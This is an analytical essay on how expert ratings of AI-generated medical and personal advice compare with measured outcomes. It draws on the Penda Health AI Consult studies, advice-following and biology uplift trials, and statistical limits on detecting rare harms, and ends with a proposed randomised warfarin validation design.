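Scores for the same answers dropped from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe" for highly vulnerable users, who had several risks at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Without a profile, o3 seems to have scored the answers as if the user were in fairly good circumstances.

Kempermann and colleagues also added up to five facts about the user to each question, so the models could adapt their answers. This raised the scores for highly vulnerable users to almost 4, still about a point below the scores o3 gave without a profile. The direction of these results is more believable than their size, because o3 may mark an answer down when a profile lists many problems, whether or not the answer would do harm, and no real user followed the advice.

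A verdict compares two answers, so it could miss this danger completely. If the patient's kidney disease makes both answers two points less safe, only the separate danger flag will change. The verdict changes when the missing fact affects one answer more than the other, for example if only the instructed answer refers the doctor to a specialist who would check the kidneys. The pharmacists therefore need the case notes they would look up before answering a real question.

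### Sound advice that clinicians ignore

AI Consult, a tool used at the Penda Health clinics in Kenya, is one of the few systems for which expert ratings can be compared with patients' outcomes. It uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning but can ignore the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. The tool also ran during visits to clinicians in the second group, but they couldn't see its warnings. At first, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning. Penda's reviewers thought the warnings were generally good, so Penda made the tool faster, coached the clinicians who had it and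 showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved warnings then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

Physicians who rated the visits found 4% fewer treatment errors with the tool in the first month and 13% fewer afterwards. The margins of error overlap, but the change suggests that how much the same kind of advice helps can depend on how people act on it. A practitioner who scored only the text of the warnings could not have detected that change.

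During the first month, the tool recommended oxygen for an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels. The infant died, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen the warnings.

A later randomised trial examined 1,000 red warnings in detail (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). A panel of family physicians judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully or not at all in only 427 cases, so they must have followed it partly in at least 289 of the 716.

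### Better ratings, similar outcomes

Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate the records of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know that the study was about an AI tool or which clinicians had it. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits to ask how they felt.

In the randomised trial, 103 clinicians worked with or without the tool, and researchers followed their patients for 14 days. The panel judged treatment failure, such as a patient returning with unresolved symptoms or needing emergency care, and rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Agweyu and colleagues describe how they hid the clinician's group from the panel when it judged treatment failure, but they don't mention doing so when it rated the notes.

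| | Expert ratings with AI Consult | Patients' outcomes with and without it |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Not feeling better: 3.8% and 4.3% |
| Agweyu and colleagues | About 1.7 times the odds of a better rating | Treatment failure: 2.2% and 2.0% |

Experts clearly preferred the documented care of clinicians who had the tool, but the trial found no statistically significant difference in outcomes, before or after adjustment. The raw failure rate was slightly lower without the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment matters because the clinics contributed very unequally to the two groups. One clinic supplied 585 patients without the tool and only 90 with it.

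These results don't show that the experts were wrong. In the earlier study, the share of patients not feeling better was about 12% lower with the tool, close to the 13% reduction in treatment errors. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 percentage points worse to 1.1 better, so the improvement in ratings may have carried over to patients fully or not at all. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, and had about 4,700 patients in each group. To detect a 13% reduction with the usual 80% chance of success, it would have needed about 45,000 in each group, even before allowing for similarities among patients of the same clinician.

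Another explanation is that most of the errors the physicians found had little effect on recovery. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. Yet only 4.3% of the patients who answered the phone said they were not feeling better. Many common illnesses get better even after a poor prescription. An unnecessary antibiotic may still do harm, but a phone call a week later is unlikely to reveal it.

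The experts also rated records rather than visits. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others, and the largest drop in errors (32%) was in history-taking. A clinician who starts writing down questions they had always asked will get a better rating without treating anyone differently. Better note-taking can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians also found fewer wrong prescriptions. In the trial, however, the panel preferred the treatment plans of clinicians with the tool, but correct antibiotic use was not clearly different. Among patients with fever, it was 42% with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

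Outcomes can mislead too. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Some patients probably wanted a drug they didn't need and left satisfied when they got it. A hospital that judged its clinicians by how many patients went elsewhere would reward inappropriate prescribing.

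A few patients can also benefit greatly even when the average barely changes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. One such child among several thousand patients would not noticeably change the failure rate.

### Other outcome trials and their limits

People may follow advice and be no better off. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve. Yet in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models, GPT-4o among them, above the top-voted advice on Reddit, including on effectiveness.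 The two studies used different questions and comparisons, so the trial doesn't prove those experts wrong.

Laboratory work adds another difficulty, because good advice is of limited use to someone who can't carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on virus research. About half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

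Such models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but in one task they often recommended the wrong materials. Novices who used them submitted their first orders sooner and were no more likely to order the right materials. An expert might have caught these errors, whereas novices largely have to trust fluent advice.

Nine completions are too few for a firm conclusion, since the completion rate with the models could be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times as high. People with the models probably got some benefit, because a larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Yet their belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks. At Penda, by contrast, all 36 clinicians with AI Consult who answered a survey said it improved their care. Users' opinions are therefore a poor substitute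 for measured outcomes.

Trials of this kind have validity problems of their own. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine recurring challenges from interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials. The one most specific to AI is that a provider may update the model during the trial, so early and late participants receive different treatments. People in the control group may also gain access to AI, which tends to shrink the measured difference between groups. Four people in the control group of the biology trial admitted to occasional use, and a configuration error at Penda gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult until someone noticed.

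Most of the trials are also small. The 16 studies that the researchers discussed with Paskov and colleagues had a median of 110 participants. Finding no effect in a trial of that size is weak evidence that the experts who expected one were wrong.

### Rare and delayed harm

A trial that shows a benefit on average may still be too small to reveal occasional serious harm. Suppose each answer independently has a probability p of containing a certain dangerous error. The chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

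(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if the pharmacists find no tenfold dosing errors in 100 instructed answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30 in every 1,000 ward questions. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, they would have to check 3,000 answers and find no such errors.

Penda's experience shows that a small review can easily miss such errors. Before the studies described above, its quality team reviewed 100 random cases from an earlier version of AI Consult. One case had too little documentation to judge, and the team found no harmful advice in the other 99. In the later trial, the panel judged 11 of 1,000 red warnings unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 somewhat so. The two reviews covered different versions and kinds of output, but if 1.1% of the early outputs had been unsafe, a random sample of 99 would have included none of them about a third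 of the time.

The rule of three assumes that the answers are independent and that raters catch every error. If 40 of the 100 questions are about warfarin and the model makes the same mistake on all or none of them, those 40 provide about as much information as one. If raters catch only a share s of the errors, the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

With 100 answers and raters who notice 60% of dangerous errors, a clean result leaves room for a rate of 5%.

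Large trials face the same problem with the outcomes that matter most. In the AI Consult trial, 14 patients in the group with the tool died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have cut the odds by 70% or nearly doubled them. The reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms.

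Some effects appear only after repeated use, so a rater can't see them in a single answer. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people talked to AI systems for a month. A relationship-seeking system improved their mood more at first, but the advantage faded and their psychosocial health did not improve. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites experiments in which flattering advice from AI made people less inclined to act for the good of others. A rater reading one of those conversations might well have called it warm and supportive.

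In the pharmacy, junior doctors who always receive a ready answer may learn less about drug interactions, though they could also learn more. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, so they seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes. The pharmacy would have to follow its doctors for months to find out which happens there.

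### How to validate the scale

Planted errors can measure whether raters notice what matters. An obvious error can identify a rater who isn't reading, but measuring detection requires errors of varying difficulty, including mistakes the model makes in practice, written in its usual confident prose. If a pharmacist catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 78%. The set should also include sound answers in clumsy prose, because a pharmacist who marks every answer down would also catch every error.

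Testing whether verdicts track real benefit and harm requires linking them to later outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the expert ratings of the 2,000 sets of notes together with clinical outcomes. Other researchers could then check whether patients with better-rated notes had fewer treatment failures. At a failure rate of 2%, they would have only about 40 failures to analyse. Clinicians may also take more care over the notes of very ill patients, which would make good notes look harmful.

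The pharmacy could avoid that confusion by randomizing. For each new question about warfarin, the model would write one answer in each arm. A pharmacist would remove any pair with a dangerous answer, then send the ward one answer chosen at random from each remaining pair. Another pharmacist would score the pair blind before anyone knew how the patient fared. The outcome could be whether the patient's next clotting result was in the target range, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. Results in range are also far more common than serious bleeds, so the study could be much smaller, although a result in range doesn't show that a bleed was prevented.

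The organisers should write down what they expect before they see any outcomes:

- In pairs with a helped verdict, more results will be in range when the ward received the instructed answer.
- In neutral pairs, it will make no material difference which answer the ward received.
- In pairs with a harmed verdict, fewer results will be in range when the ward received the instructed answer.

If results improve equally in all three groups, the instruction works but the verdicts don't identify where it works. The predictions need to be set in advance, for the same reason as the counting rules. The biology trial shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. In the planned comparison, the completion rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but it was 1.32 times in a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted afterwards and labelled as such.

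With 1,000 questions and the same 49/36/15 split as before, the pharmacy would have 490 helped pairs, with about 245 wards receiving each kind of answer. If the better answer raised the share of results in range from 60% to 70%, the difference would be about 2.3 standard errors, and the pharmacy would detect it more often than not. The 150 harmed pairs would give 75 wards in each group, and a 10-point drop would be about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. To test the harmed verdicts as precisely as the helped ones, the pharmacy would need about 3,300 questions.
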